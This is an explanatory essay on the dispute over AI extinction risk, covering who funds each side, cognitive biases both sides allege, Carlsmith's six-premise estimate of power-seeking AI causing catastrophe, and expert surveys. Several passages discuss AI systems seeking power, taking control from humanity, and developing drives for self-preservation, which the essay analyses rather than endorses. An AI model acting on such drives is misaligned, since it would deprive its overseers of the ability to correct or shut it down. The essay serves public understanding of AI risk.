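Newport could still be right that language models will never lead to superintelligence. It is hard to tell whether the 2025 AAAI respondents were right, because companies have changed how they train models as well as making them bigger. But skeptics who cite AI's long record of disappointment should also count the last 15 years, in which AI has repeatedly done things that experts thought were far off.

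Progress in AI has not undermined Nilsson's low estimate of the danger, because he expected AI to become very capable and still thought extinction unlikely. Plaisted and Cohen were calm largely because AI was so hard to build, so anyone who agrees with them today needs a different reason.

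## What have investigations of funding shown about each side?

Besides the salaries and shareholdings in this dispute, foundations, companies and rich individuals pay for fellowships, think tanks and election campaigns. Reporters have spent several years finding out who pays whom. Payments are easier to document than motives because they leave records, but those records don't show what recipients believed before they were paid.

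### Open Philanthropy in Washington

The best-known investigation of money behind AI risk concern is Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023). It examined Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism and now called Coefficient Giving. Most of the foundation's money came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

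Politico found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that the foundation had "effectively created" in 2022, when it set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows. Three senators leading the Senate's work on AI each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a license to build advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

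The fellowships were a small part of what the foundation spent on policy. It gave $97 million in two grants to a technology think tank at Georgetown University, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In the spring of 2023 it gave another think tank, the RAND Corporation, more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity. The foundation also had ties to AI companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and the foundation's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

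Critics quoted in the article said the fellows would steer Congress toward extinction risk and away from present problems such as biased software and misinformation. They also suspected regulatory capture, because the licensing rules that the foundation's experts recommended could benefit OpenAI and Anthropic.

The people and organizations named in the article mostly disputed these conclusions rather than the payments. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for the foundation, said it took no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that strict rules for the most powerful models would cost rich companies more than small ones. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Remco Zwetsloot, who ran Horizon, said the fellowship had no policy goals and didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. RAND and CSET said donors didn't control their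 conclusions. Levine and Zwetsloot also pointed out that other groups, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, pay for congressional fellows.

The companies disagreed about licensing, which weakens the suspicion about it. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to require licenses, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly opposed them that June because they looked "like picking winners".

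Politico showed that the fellows had access, but it didn't identify a senator who changed position because of one or a clause that one of them put into a bill. The closest thing to evidence of persuasion is Senator Mitt Romney's remark that testimony from several experts, including a RAND researcher, "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", which suggests he was already frightened.

### The super PACs

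Investigations of money on the other side have focused on elections. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws.

The network's main donors are publicly known. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $25 million. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together. The network supports Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission.

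Public First, a network that supports stronger safeguards, started a few months later to counter it. Public First also has one super PAC for each party. Its parent, the nonprofit Public First Action, doesn't have to name its donors, though one of them, Anthropic, has come forward. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) puts Anthropic's donations to the nonprofit at $40 million. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page in a database of technology companies' political spending, lists only $20 million, probably because it missed a second gift of the same size.

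Anthropic stipulated that the nonprofit Public First Action could not spend this money on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). This condition matters less than it seems to, because Public First Action also gives money to the network's super PACs, and if Anthropic pays for its other work, more of other donors' money can go to campaigns.

Leading the Future has attracted more scrutiny for how it spends its money. In May 2026 a watchdog, the Campaign Legal Center, filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law. The group says in *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* that the super PAC Think Big sent 96.8% of its spending to one new company, Lantern Production Consultants, and that the super PAC American Mission sent 94.4% to another, Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were formed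 on the same day, a few weeks before the super PACs began buying ads on a large scale. The group thinks the companies can't have supplied everything the super PACs reported buying, and must have passed the money on to established firms that the super PACs were legally required to name.

The Intercept later traced $21.3 million in payments from the super PACs to Lantern and $17.4 million to Summit Ridge, both registered in Delaware, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). If the complaint is right, these companies hide the firms that worked on the campaigns, not the donors. The Campaign Legal Center suggests that those firms feared bad publicity, or didn't want politicians of one party to see them helping the other. Leading the Future has said that its tactics are legal. The FEC had too few members in October to rule on the complaint.

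### What the money bought in 2026

The published totals for the November 2026 election differ because they count different things. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) uses a tracker that found $79 million in spending by AI super PACs on House and Senate races. Gage uses another tracker, run by the publication Transformer, which had counted $72.3 million by November 6. Of that, $27.9 million came from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that want more regulation. The $44.4 million covers several groups besides Public First, including Guardrails Alliance, which takes money from AI workers and teachers' unions.

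Transformer's figure for the industry is probably too low. Sledge counted $50.7 million in spending by Leading the Future and Public First in the primaries alone. About $22 million of that was Public First's, which leaves more than $28 million for Leading the Future. Wired reported that Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, which brings its total to around $38 million. That is close to the sum that went to the two Delaware companies.

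| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | About $100 million at its launch; over $125 million by May 2026 | $12.9 million in its super PACs by October; at least $40 million in its parent nonprofit |
| Spent on federal races | About $38 million | About $23 million by October |
| Largest known donors | Andreessen, $25 million; Horowitz, $25 million; the Brockmans, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million (not for elections); Dario Amodei, $1 million |
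| Not disclosed | Firms behind most of its spending | Other donors to its parent nonprofit |
| Notable results in November | One Democrat won; three Republicans lost | Four Democrats and one Republican won; four Republicans lost |

The $125 million figure comes from Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) and may include promises as well as payments. Brockman later withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI, according to Curi's *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026). Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election. Both networks' reports on the final weeks were due on December 3, so the totals could change.

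The table also leaves out state elections. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes spending there by both sides, and Meta has set up its own committees for state races.

Party explains the November results better than money does. In the races behind the table's last row, every Democrat that either network supported won, and every Republican lost except Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. In one Florida district where the two networks backed opposing candidates, the Democrat won even though Public First spent about three times as much supporting the Republican as the other network spent supporting the Democrat.

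Candidates backed by Leading the Future won many safe seats, but that doesn't demonstrate much power. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that an industry can build an impressive record by giving modest sums to candidates who were going to win anyway. The same caution applies to groups that want regulation. Two such groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, saw all 11 of their targets lose, but one Republican senator was on both lists and nearly all the other targets were also Republicans.

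It is also hard to say how much AI mattered to voters. In one poll, 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Yet *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that more people named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. It still calls the results a success for people who want AI regulated.

### The fight over Alex Bores

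The two networks fought hardest in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on advanced AI. Public First spent $13.2 million to support him, by Citation Needed's count. Other groups that favor regulation also supported him, and *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts the total spent for him at $19 million.

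Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who told the AI companies in his victory speech that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you". Lasher had been the favorite and had $10 million in help from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. He had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue the same AI policies as Bores. So the $8 million Leading the Future spent to stop Bores did not keep a supporter of regulation from winning, and Public First's preferred candidate lost to someone who had promised the policies it wanted.

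Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a message to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted to warn them that anyone who pushes for regulation without consulting the industry will become a target, while Public First wanted to show them that they would have support.

Ads funded by AI super PACs often have little to do with AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad, from Think Big, praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's movement. Another praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Such ads may help elect a candidate, but they contain no evidence about whether superintelligence is dangerous.

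### Creating, selecting and amplifying beliefs

Money can create a belief. A graduate with no opinion about AI might accept a fellowship because it pays well, spend a year among worried colleagues and become worried too. Money can also select people who already believe, if the funder prefers applicants who share its fears. Or it can amplify an existing belief, if the funder pays a researcher who was already worried to write reports and testify in the Senate.

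Creation, selection and amplification would each bring many worried experts to Washington, but only under creation would the money be the reason they were worried. Selection and amplification can still mislead the public. If a foundation pays the most worried tenth of a field to speak and nobody pays the rest, lawmakers will think the field is more worried than it is. If an industry pays the calmest tenth instead, they will think the field is calmer than it is.

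Bores wrote his bill before Public First existed, so its money can't have led him to write it. No AI company spent heavily to elect Lasher, yet he wanted much the same rules as Bores, which means that a politician can reach that position without that kind of spending.

Dates are less useful for the fellows, because many were early in their careers and their views may still have been forming. It would help to know whether grantees who stopped worrying about AI risk kept their grants. If they did, the foundation isn't paying for an opinion. If they didn't, it is at least selecting for one, and other grantees have a reason to keep quiet about their doubts. An even better test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Horizon could ask both groups about AI risk when they apply and again two years later. If the fellows' worry had grown more than the other group's, the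 fellowship would probably be the cause, though they might have learned something true there.

None of the investigations includes a comparison like this. Politico's findings point mostly to selection. Open Philanthropy wrote in a 2022 document that the program was open to people who shared its concern with global catastrophes. That seems to conflict with Zwetsloot's statement that Horizon didn't screen for such beliefs, although Open Philanthropy also wrote that the program valued "ideological diversity" and didn't expect any particular worldview. With the large grants, too, the foundation seems to have looked for someone it already agreed with. Jason Matheny, a leading figure in effective altruism, was the founding director of CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded, and he was running RAND when the foundation gave it money to spend as he saw fit.

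Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, suggested to Politico that the movement was creating beliefs. He said it reached students early, when views "get locked in place for a long time". That is plausible, but the article has no information about what any student thought before and after the movement reached them. The evidence about companies that fund computer science professors also lacks information about what the professors thought before and after they were funded.

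On the other side, reporting on Leading the Future hasn't shown that the network influenced the candidates it supported, who by October included more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans. A reporter would need to find candidates who took a softer position on AI after the support arrived, or after they saw what happened to Bores. Even that might only show that they had become more careful about what they said, since a legislator could drop a bill to avoid $8 million in hostile ads and still privately fear AI.

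Some donors on the safety side say they want to prevent this kind of silence. Curi interviewed Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community. He said he began giving after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising, because he didn't want politicians to feel they "can't say anything". His movement had worried about AI for years before that, so his rivals' money explains the timing of his donations much better than it explains his beliefs. Kovacevich thinks Leading the Future was itself a reaction to the other side, formed in response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws.

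### How reporters treat each side

Reporters and watchdogs have used harsh language about both sides. Politico ran a headline saying that a network had taken over Washington, based on a dozen or so fellows and some large grants. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, then retold the story as one of "covertly wielding influence", though Horizon listed its fellows on its website. Lazzaro also made the useful comparison that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, more than 20 times what Open Philanthropy set aside for the first fellows.

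The Campaign Legal Center wrote of Leading the Future's payments that "This setup is illegal" before the FEC had decided anything. Its evidence includes names, percentages and dates, but it infers from the circumstances that there are hidden suppliers and hasn't identified any of them.

Writers explain the two sides' motives differently. They usually assume that Andreessen and Brockman want light regulation because they have invested in AI, and seldom ask whether they would want it anyway. Critics of Open Philanthropy tend to accept that its belief is sincere, but treat the sincerity as part of the problem. Politico calls effective altruism "fixated" on existential risk and cites its "ideological zeal", but also adds a profit motive. Writers explain Anthropic's motives in both ways. Citation Needed describes Public First as a network that "claims to be pushing" for stronger regulation, and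 reports critics' suspicion that Anthropic wants rules that would help its business. But Public First spent more than half of its money on Bores, who had written such rules.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) applies the same standard to all the donors it covers. It finds that OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman, Brockman, Andreessen, Horowitz and others gave more than $180 million to political groups before the election, and it objects to all of this money because a few rich donors can drown out everyone else. That objection applies whether or not the donors are sincere. But treating them as a single industry buying favorable policy hides that they were paying for opposite policies.

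## Do cognitive biases explain one side better than the other?

People can misjudge AI even if nobody pays them to have an opinion about it. Since the 1970s, psychologists have run many experiments in which people tend to err in the same direction. They call such a predictable error a cognitive bias, and each side in the AI dispute uses this research to explain the other's views.

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) applied research on cognitive biases to disasters that could kill everyone. He wrote that no one had yet run experiments on how people judge such disasters. The experiments he described were about subjects like insurance and drowning birds, so they can suggest that a bias also distorts judgments of AI risk, but they can't show it.

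### Why skeptics might be too calm

Normalcy bias is the expectation that life will go on as usual, which leads people to underrate dangers they have never experienced. In a 1962 study that Yudkowsky cites, Kates reported a similar tendency among people on flood plains, who were "very much prisoners of their experience" and treated the floods they remembered as the worst that could happen. Humanity has never gone extinct, so people might treat extinction as impossible in the same way.

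Other people's calm can have a similar effect. In an experiment, Latané and Darley let smoke into a room. Of the people who were alone, 75% left to report it, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. AI researchers who see that their colleagues aren't alarmed may likewise decide that there is no emergency, while their colleagues draw the same conclusion from them.

Scope neglect is the failure to care more about a problem when it is much larger. Researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Yudkowsky thinks people also fail to feel how much worse it would be to lose everyone than to lose millions. But this experiment measured how much people cared about the birds, not how likely they thought the birds were to drown. Scope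 neglect might therefore explain why someone who accepts a 10% chance of extinction does nothing about it, but it can't easily explain why someone else puts the chance near zero.

People worried about AI also say that skeptics dismiss the danger because it sounds absurd. Yudkowsky's best example is the physicist Enrico Fermi's response when Leo Szilard proposed using a chain reaction to build nuclear weapons. Fermi replied "Nuts!" because he thought the possibility too remote to investigate. Still, most predictions that sound absurd are false, so doubting them is usually sensible, but it is a mistake to refuse to look at the evidence for a particular one.

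### Why worried people might be too alarmed

Availability bias is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In a 1978 study, people thought murder killed more Americans than diabetes or stomach cancer, when it killed fewer. A later study found that such errors closely matched how often newspapers reported each kind of death. Films about murderous robots could make an AI takeover seem likely in the same way. Yudkowsky himself complains that journalists cite the Terminator films as if they were documentaries.

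Detail can also make a story more convincing when it should have the opposite effect, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. At a forecasting conference, one group of analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would break off. The second group gave the higher figure, though two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. A reader who believes in an AI catastrophe because *AI 2027* gives it a date and a weapon would be making this mistake, and so would a skeptic who feels safe because of a detailed story about how governments will keep AI under control.

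Some accusations of bias against people worried about AI risk come from others who share their worry. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suspects a habit of thought in which "any force that isn't zero is taken to be arbitrarily intense". Someone with this habit thinks that nothing can stop companies that have any incentive to build dangerous AI, and that a delay is worthless unless it can last forever. Grace calls this a weak guess that may well be unfair, and cites no experiment for it.

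The arguments people encounter may also be a biased sample. Because people choose their work partly by what they believe, those who find the case for AI danger convincing may spend years improving it, while few people spend as long on the case against it. A newcomer would then meet a more polished case for concern than for skepticism, whichever was right. (Religions have the same advantage, since more people work full-time defending them than criticizing them.) The imbalance matters less as a debate gets older and both sides have time to find their best arguments, but it can also affect people who know the subject well. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) says that his friends and colleagues are heavily selected for concern about AI, and that this probably distorts his thinking.

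People less often blame their own biases for leading them to the wrong side. In *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk*, a former believer who already had skills that bring money and respect says the only thing left to want was "cosmic significance". Working to save humanity from AI offered that. A wish to matter could equally attract someone to building AI in the hope of ending disease.

Other biases in Yudkowsky's chapter are just as easy to turn on either side.

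| Bias | Experiment | How it might affect skeptics | How it might affect worried people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring, or staying too close to a starting number | A wheel of fortune stopped at 15 or 65 before people guessed what percentage of African countries were in the UN. Their median guesses were 25 and 45. | They start from zero and don't move far enough. | They start from a friend's 20% and don't move far enough. |
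| Affect heuristic, or judging risks and benefits by a general liking or dislike | People who learned that a technology was riskier also thought it less beneficial, though they had learned nothing about its benefits. | They love the technology, so it seems safe. | They dislike the companies, so the technology seems deadly. |
| Disconfirmation bias, or judging unwelcome arguments more harshly | Students put more effort into attacking arguments against their own views on gun control. | They look for flaws only in the warnings. | They look for flaws only in the reassurances. |
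| Overconfidence | People gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer. The answer fell outside 43% of the time. | They are sure that nothing will happen. | They are sure that everyone will die. |

Yudkowsky seems to have experienced the affect heuristic himself. When he first thought about future technologies, he expected the greatest benefits from AI, and it gave him "not the least anxiety". After studying the subject in more detail, he still expected great benefits, but AI had become one of his main worries.

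### One calculation, two accusations

Suppose that AI will destroy humanity only if six things happen, and that each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened. Each step is likely, but the chance of all six is 0.8<sup>6</sup>, or about 26%. People tend to overestimate the chance that several likely events will all occur, so a skeptic can argue that worried people find each step plausible and forget to multiply the probabilities.

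But someone could also reach 26% by being slightly too cautious at every step. If each step's probability should have been 90% instead of 80%, the overall probability would be 53%, about twice as high. In a 2016 Facebook post, Yudkowsky called this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who had listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance and concluded that Trump had about a 2% chance overall. After Trump had passed the first four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while the probability on prediction markets was 74%.

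Yudkowsky thinks forecasters make this mistake mainly because they don't imagine the earlier stages vividly enough. A Trump who has already won months of primaries is a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind. Forecasters also avoid figures close to 0% or 100%, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages. They may also forget that an event can happen without some of the stages.

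One famous wrong forecast doesn't discredit splitting questions into stages, though. A commenter who took part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting competition, recalled that its best forecasters did this all the time.

Carlsmith made the best-known calculation of this kind for AI, in a report for Open Philanthropy, where he worked. He used six premises to estimate the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, about the same premises. Each percentage below assumes that the premises listed before it are true.

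| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build very capable AI that makes plans and understands power | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
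| They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, multiplied | About 5% | About 0.2% |

Carlsmith expected the objection that splitting the question into six premises had made his answer too low. He rewrote the argument with only three and again got about 5%, though he admitted he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also pointed out that an argument with few premises can hide how many things have to happen. He didn't put much trust in the result. His lowest and highest plausible inputs gave about 1% and about 40%, and his main estimate moved between 1% and 10%, partly with his mood. By May 2022, his main estimate was above 10%.

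The superforecasters' answers provide some evidence about AI itself. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023), Carlsmith reports that their overall estimate was 1%, about five times the product of their median estimates for the individual premises. Yudkowsky would expect a gap in this direction. But the gap could arise without bias, because each median can come from a different person, and such medians needn't multiply to the group's overall estimate.

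The superforecasters gave powerful AI a higher probability than Carlsmith did, so the simplest form of normalcy bias, failing to imagine the technology, doesn't explain why they were calm. They disagreed with him mostly about what would happen after people built it. They might still have assumed too readily that society would cope, as it has with other technologies, but we can't tell from their forecasts whether they did.

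### Many routes to disaster

Splitting a question can make an estimate too high as well. If AI could destroy humanity in six independent ways, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95<sup>6</sup>, which is also about 26%. Someone who overestimates each chance by five percentage points gets 47%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes this error and adds that people rarely do the calculation. More often, they say there are many ways for things to go wrong and leave the listener to imagine a high probability.

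Max Harms, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, gives a neater example, in which humanity has to survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years. Someone who knows nothing about any particular year gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving each one. That optimistic-sounding estimate implies a 63% chance of disaster over the century.

Harms was criticizing a blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, who had multiplied the probabilities of five stages to get a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI would kill or disempower everyone. The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and thought he had avoided it. He added that people often make the opposite mistake and forget to multiply. Harms replied that he had committed the fallacy in all three ways Yudkowsky describes. Neither writer is a skeptic, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks a 2.6% risk is insanely high and wants more people to work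 on AI safety.

People have to study AI and the companies that build it to learn whether an AI catastrophe is more like a chain of steps or a set of alternatives. If a technical fix, a global ban or an early warning would each be enough to save humanity, then all of them must fail for disaster to happen. But every company would have to be careful if a single careless one could undo the others' caution. Arithmetic can't settle which description is right, and accusing each other of bias doesn't help.

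### Bulverism and the bias blind spot

C. S. Lewis invented the word "Bulverism" for assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining how they came to be wrong. He named it after an imaginary man, Ezekiel Bulver, who as a boy heard his mother answer his father's claim about triangles with "you say that because you are a man". A Bulverist claims reasons for his own side and tries to show "that the other man has causes and not reasons", a complaint of Lewis's quoted in a reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017).

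It is reasonable to explain a mistake once someone has shown that it is one. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky similarly asks, "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" He tells readers to refute an opponent's factual errors before discussing the opponent's psychology.

Yudkowsky didn't follow this advice very well in 2016. In a post, he called an estimate by Jeff Kaufman an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the multiple-stage fallacy. Kaufman had calculated that cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, was unlikely to work. Yudkowsky also wrote that "a motivated skeptic" would be tempted to list more stages. Kaufman answered that he had already made each figure depend on the earlier ones. He also said he would love cryonics to work because he didn't want to lose the people he cared about, so if he had a motive, it was to reach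 the opposite conclusion.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) compares doubts about AI risk with other kinds of scientific skepticism, looks for their root causes and suggests ways to reduce these doubts among AI researchers. Reducing the doubts makes sense only if they are mistaken. A skeptic could write the same kind of article about concern and suggest ways to reduce it, but would first need to show that the concern was mistaken.

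Psychologists have found that people readily see biases in others but miss them in themselves. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross called this the bias blind spot in 2002. In one of their studies, Stanford students rated themselves less prone to various biases than the average American. In another, people who had rated themselves better than average still insisted that they had been objective, even after reading how a bias toward rating oneself highly could have affected them. The usual explanation is that people look for bias in themselves by examining their own thoughts, where they find only their reasons, but judge others by what they say and do.

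The bias blind spot predicts the exchange about AI quite well. It implies that skeptics will think worried people love a good story, worried people will think skeptics can't imagine anything new, and both will feel that they have simply followed the evidence. Knowing more about bias may not help. In the experiments on gun control and affirmative action, the students who knew most about politics were the most biased, because they had more knowledge to use against arguments they disliked. Yudkowsky warns that learning a list of biases can do the same harm by giving clever people a new objection to anything they don't want to hear.

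### A fair test

A bias that affects everyone equally can't explain why people disagree. To explain the dispute with a bias, researchers would have to show that the bias affects one side more, or pushes the sides in opposite directions, and that it is strong enough to account for much of the gap between risk estimates of 1% and 20%.

Researchers could recruit people from both sides and randomly assign them to read either a detailed story of an AI takeover or a one-line description of the same outcome. If the story raised worried people's risk estimates much more than skeptics', vividness would be a better explanation of concern than it is now. Researchers could also ask some participants for a single probability of disaster, others for the probability of each of six steps to disaster, and others for the probability of each step humanity must take to survive. Skeptics might give low estimates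 only when they multiply steps to disaster. To test normalcy bias, researchers could check whether skeptics also underrate unfamiliar dangers unrelated to AI.

We don't know the true probability of extinction, so the researchers could check only whether people's answers obeyed the rules of probability and whether their forecasts of nearer events came true. Someone who failed both checks might still be right about AI.

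## What separates concerned and skeptical experts?

Many explanations of this dispute come from writers who looked closely at only one side. A few researchers have asked concerned and skeptical experts the same questions, which makes it easier to see where the two groups differ.

### The large surveys

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely future advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 2,778 participants had all published at leading AI conferences or journals (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*), and 1,321 of them answered the question with this exact wording. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher than the median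 because some researchers gave very high probabilities.

In the 2024 survey that Alexander cites, over half of the respondents gave at least 10%. The median may therefore have doubled in a year, unless the two surveys' questions differed.

Where experts work seems to make little difference. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median risk estimate in 2023 was at least 5% in both industry and academia. People who had been undergraduates in Asia gave higher estimates than others, and women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, than men. These comparisons don't show whether senior researchers are less concerned than junior ones, so they can't test the idea that AI winters made veterans skeptical.

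A University College London survey seems to contradict all this. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked researchers in the summer of 2024 to name their biggest worry about AI. Only 3% named existential risk. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, adds that the 3% figure was much the same in universities and companies. But company researchers agreed more often that the public worries too much about AI.

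Both results can be true. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry most about misinformation, because it is already spreading. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers, since another 4% named alignment and control, and 1% named a loss of human agency.

Each survey also suits the people who ran it. AI Impacts is interested in extreme risks and asked for their probability. O'Donovan and Karanam's team thinks that AI safety researchers pay too much attention to such risks, and offers its 3% as a "corrective". But we can't infer what researchers worry about most from the probability they give for extinction, or that probability from a list of their top worries.

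In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, objected that many of the AI Impacts survey's questions were written from the viewpoint of people who already fear extinction. A question about extinction can make it seem a real possibility, and respondents who aren't used to probabilities may write 5% when they mean "very unlikely". AI Impacts points out that its invitation didn't mention risk and that four differently worded questions all produced medians of 5% or 10%. However, all four mentioned extinction, so their agreement doesn't answer his objection. A more useful comparison would be between the half of respondents who first answered a question about everyday dangers and the half who didn't.

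The London question also frames the issue, by making people choose a single worry. The 4,260 responses that O'Donovan and colleagues analyzed also came from a smaller share of the researchers invited, about 4% compared with 15% for AI Impacts. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. People who already care about a question are more likely to answer it, and this can greatly affect the results. For example, before a public event at Harvard on AI and extinction, the audience's average estimate was 50.5%.

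O'Donovan and colleagues also asked whether AGI was inevitable, and 51% of respondents said it was. Among them, 5% named extinction or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who thought AGI was inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. So belief in powerful AI goes with more fear in some people and more enthusiasm in others, as one would expect if concerned insiders and industry optimists share that belief.

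### Does skepticism come from ignorance?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or publications in AI, about two-thirds of them academics, and asked how much they agreed with nine statements.

Experts who thought future AIs would be "tools without their own goals or drives" were also more likely to think that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Those who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control were more likely to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field calls the two outlooks "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". Jerry Kaplan, who thinks computers have only the goals people give them, is a good example of the first.

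These are tendencies, though, and many people don't fit either outlook neatly. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety research, including instrumental convergence, the idea that staying switched on and acquiring resources would help an AI achieve almost any goal. Many people who worry about AI use it to explain why an AI might seek power even if nobody designed it to. Only 21% of respondents knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Among those who knew it, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest.

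Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But people who already fear AI have more reason to read about it, so concern could also lead to familiarity. Knowing a subject's vocabulary is not evidence that its claims are true, since astrologers know the vocabulary of their subject just as doctors do.

The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was weak (−0.23), so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The sample also included up to ten safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through the fellowship program that funded his study. Safety researchers know the terms and are worried about the risks, so a few of them could produce much of a correlation this small.

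A skeptic could also argue from ignorance, saying that worried people perhaps fear AI because they don't know enough about how it works. The safety researchers in the sample knew slightly less than the others about some standard machine learning methods, such as Markov random fields. This explanation has the same weakness as Field's, since people who fear future systems may choose to study other things.

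Field ran an experiment that could separate cause from effect. He randomly assigned people to read one of four short texts. Three were warnings, including a passage by Stuart Russell and a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Hardly anyone's views changed in any group. This is weak evidence against ignorance as an explanation, because people learn little from a few minutes of reading and only 87 people reached the questions that followed.

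The 2023 survey provides stronger evidence. AI Impacts looked separately at researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of machines smarter than humans, and their median estimate of the risk was also 5%. If unfamiliarity were the main reason for dismissing the danger, their estimate should have been lower than everyone else's.

### Eight weeks of argument

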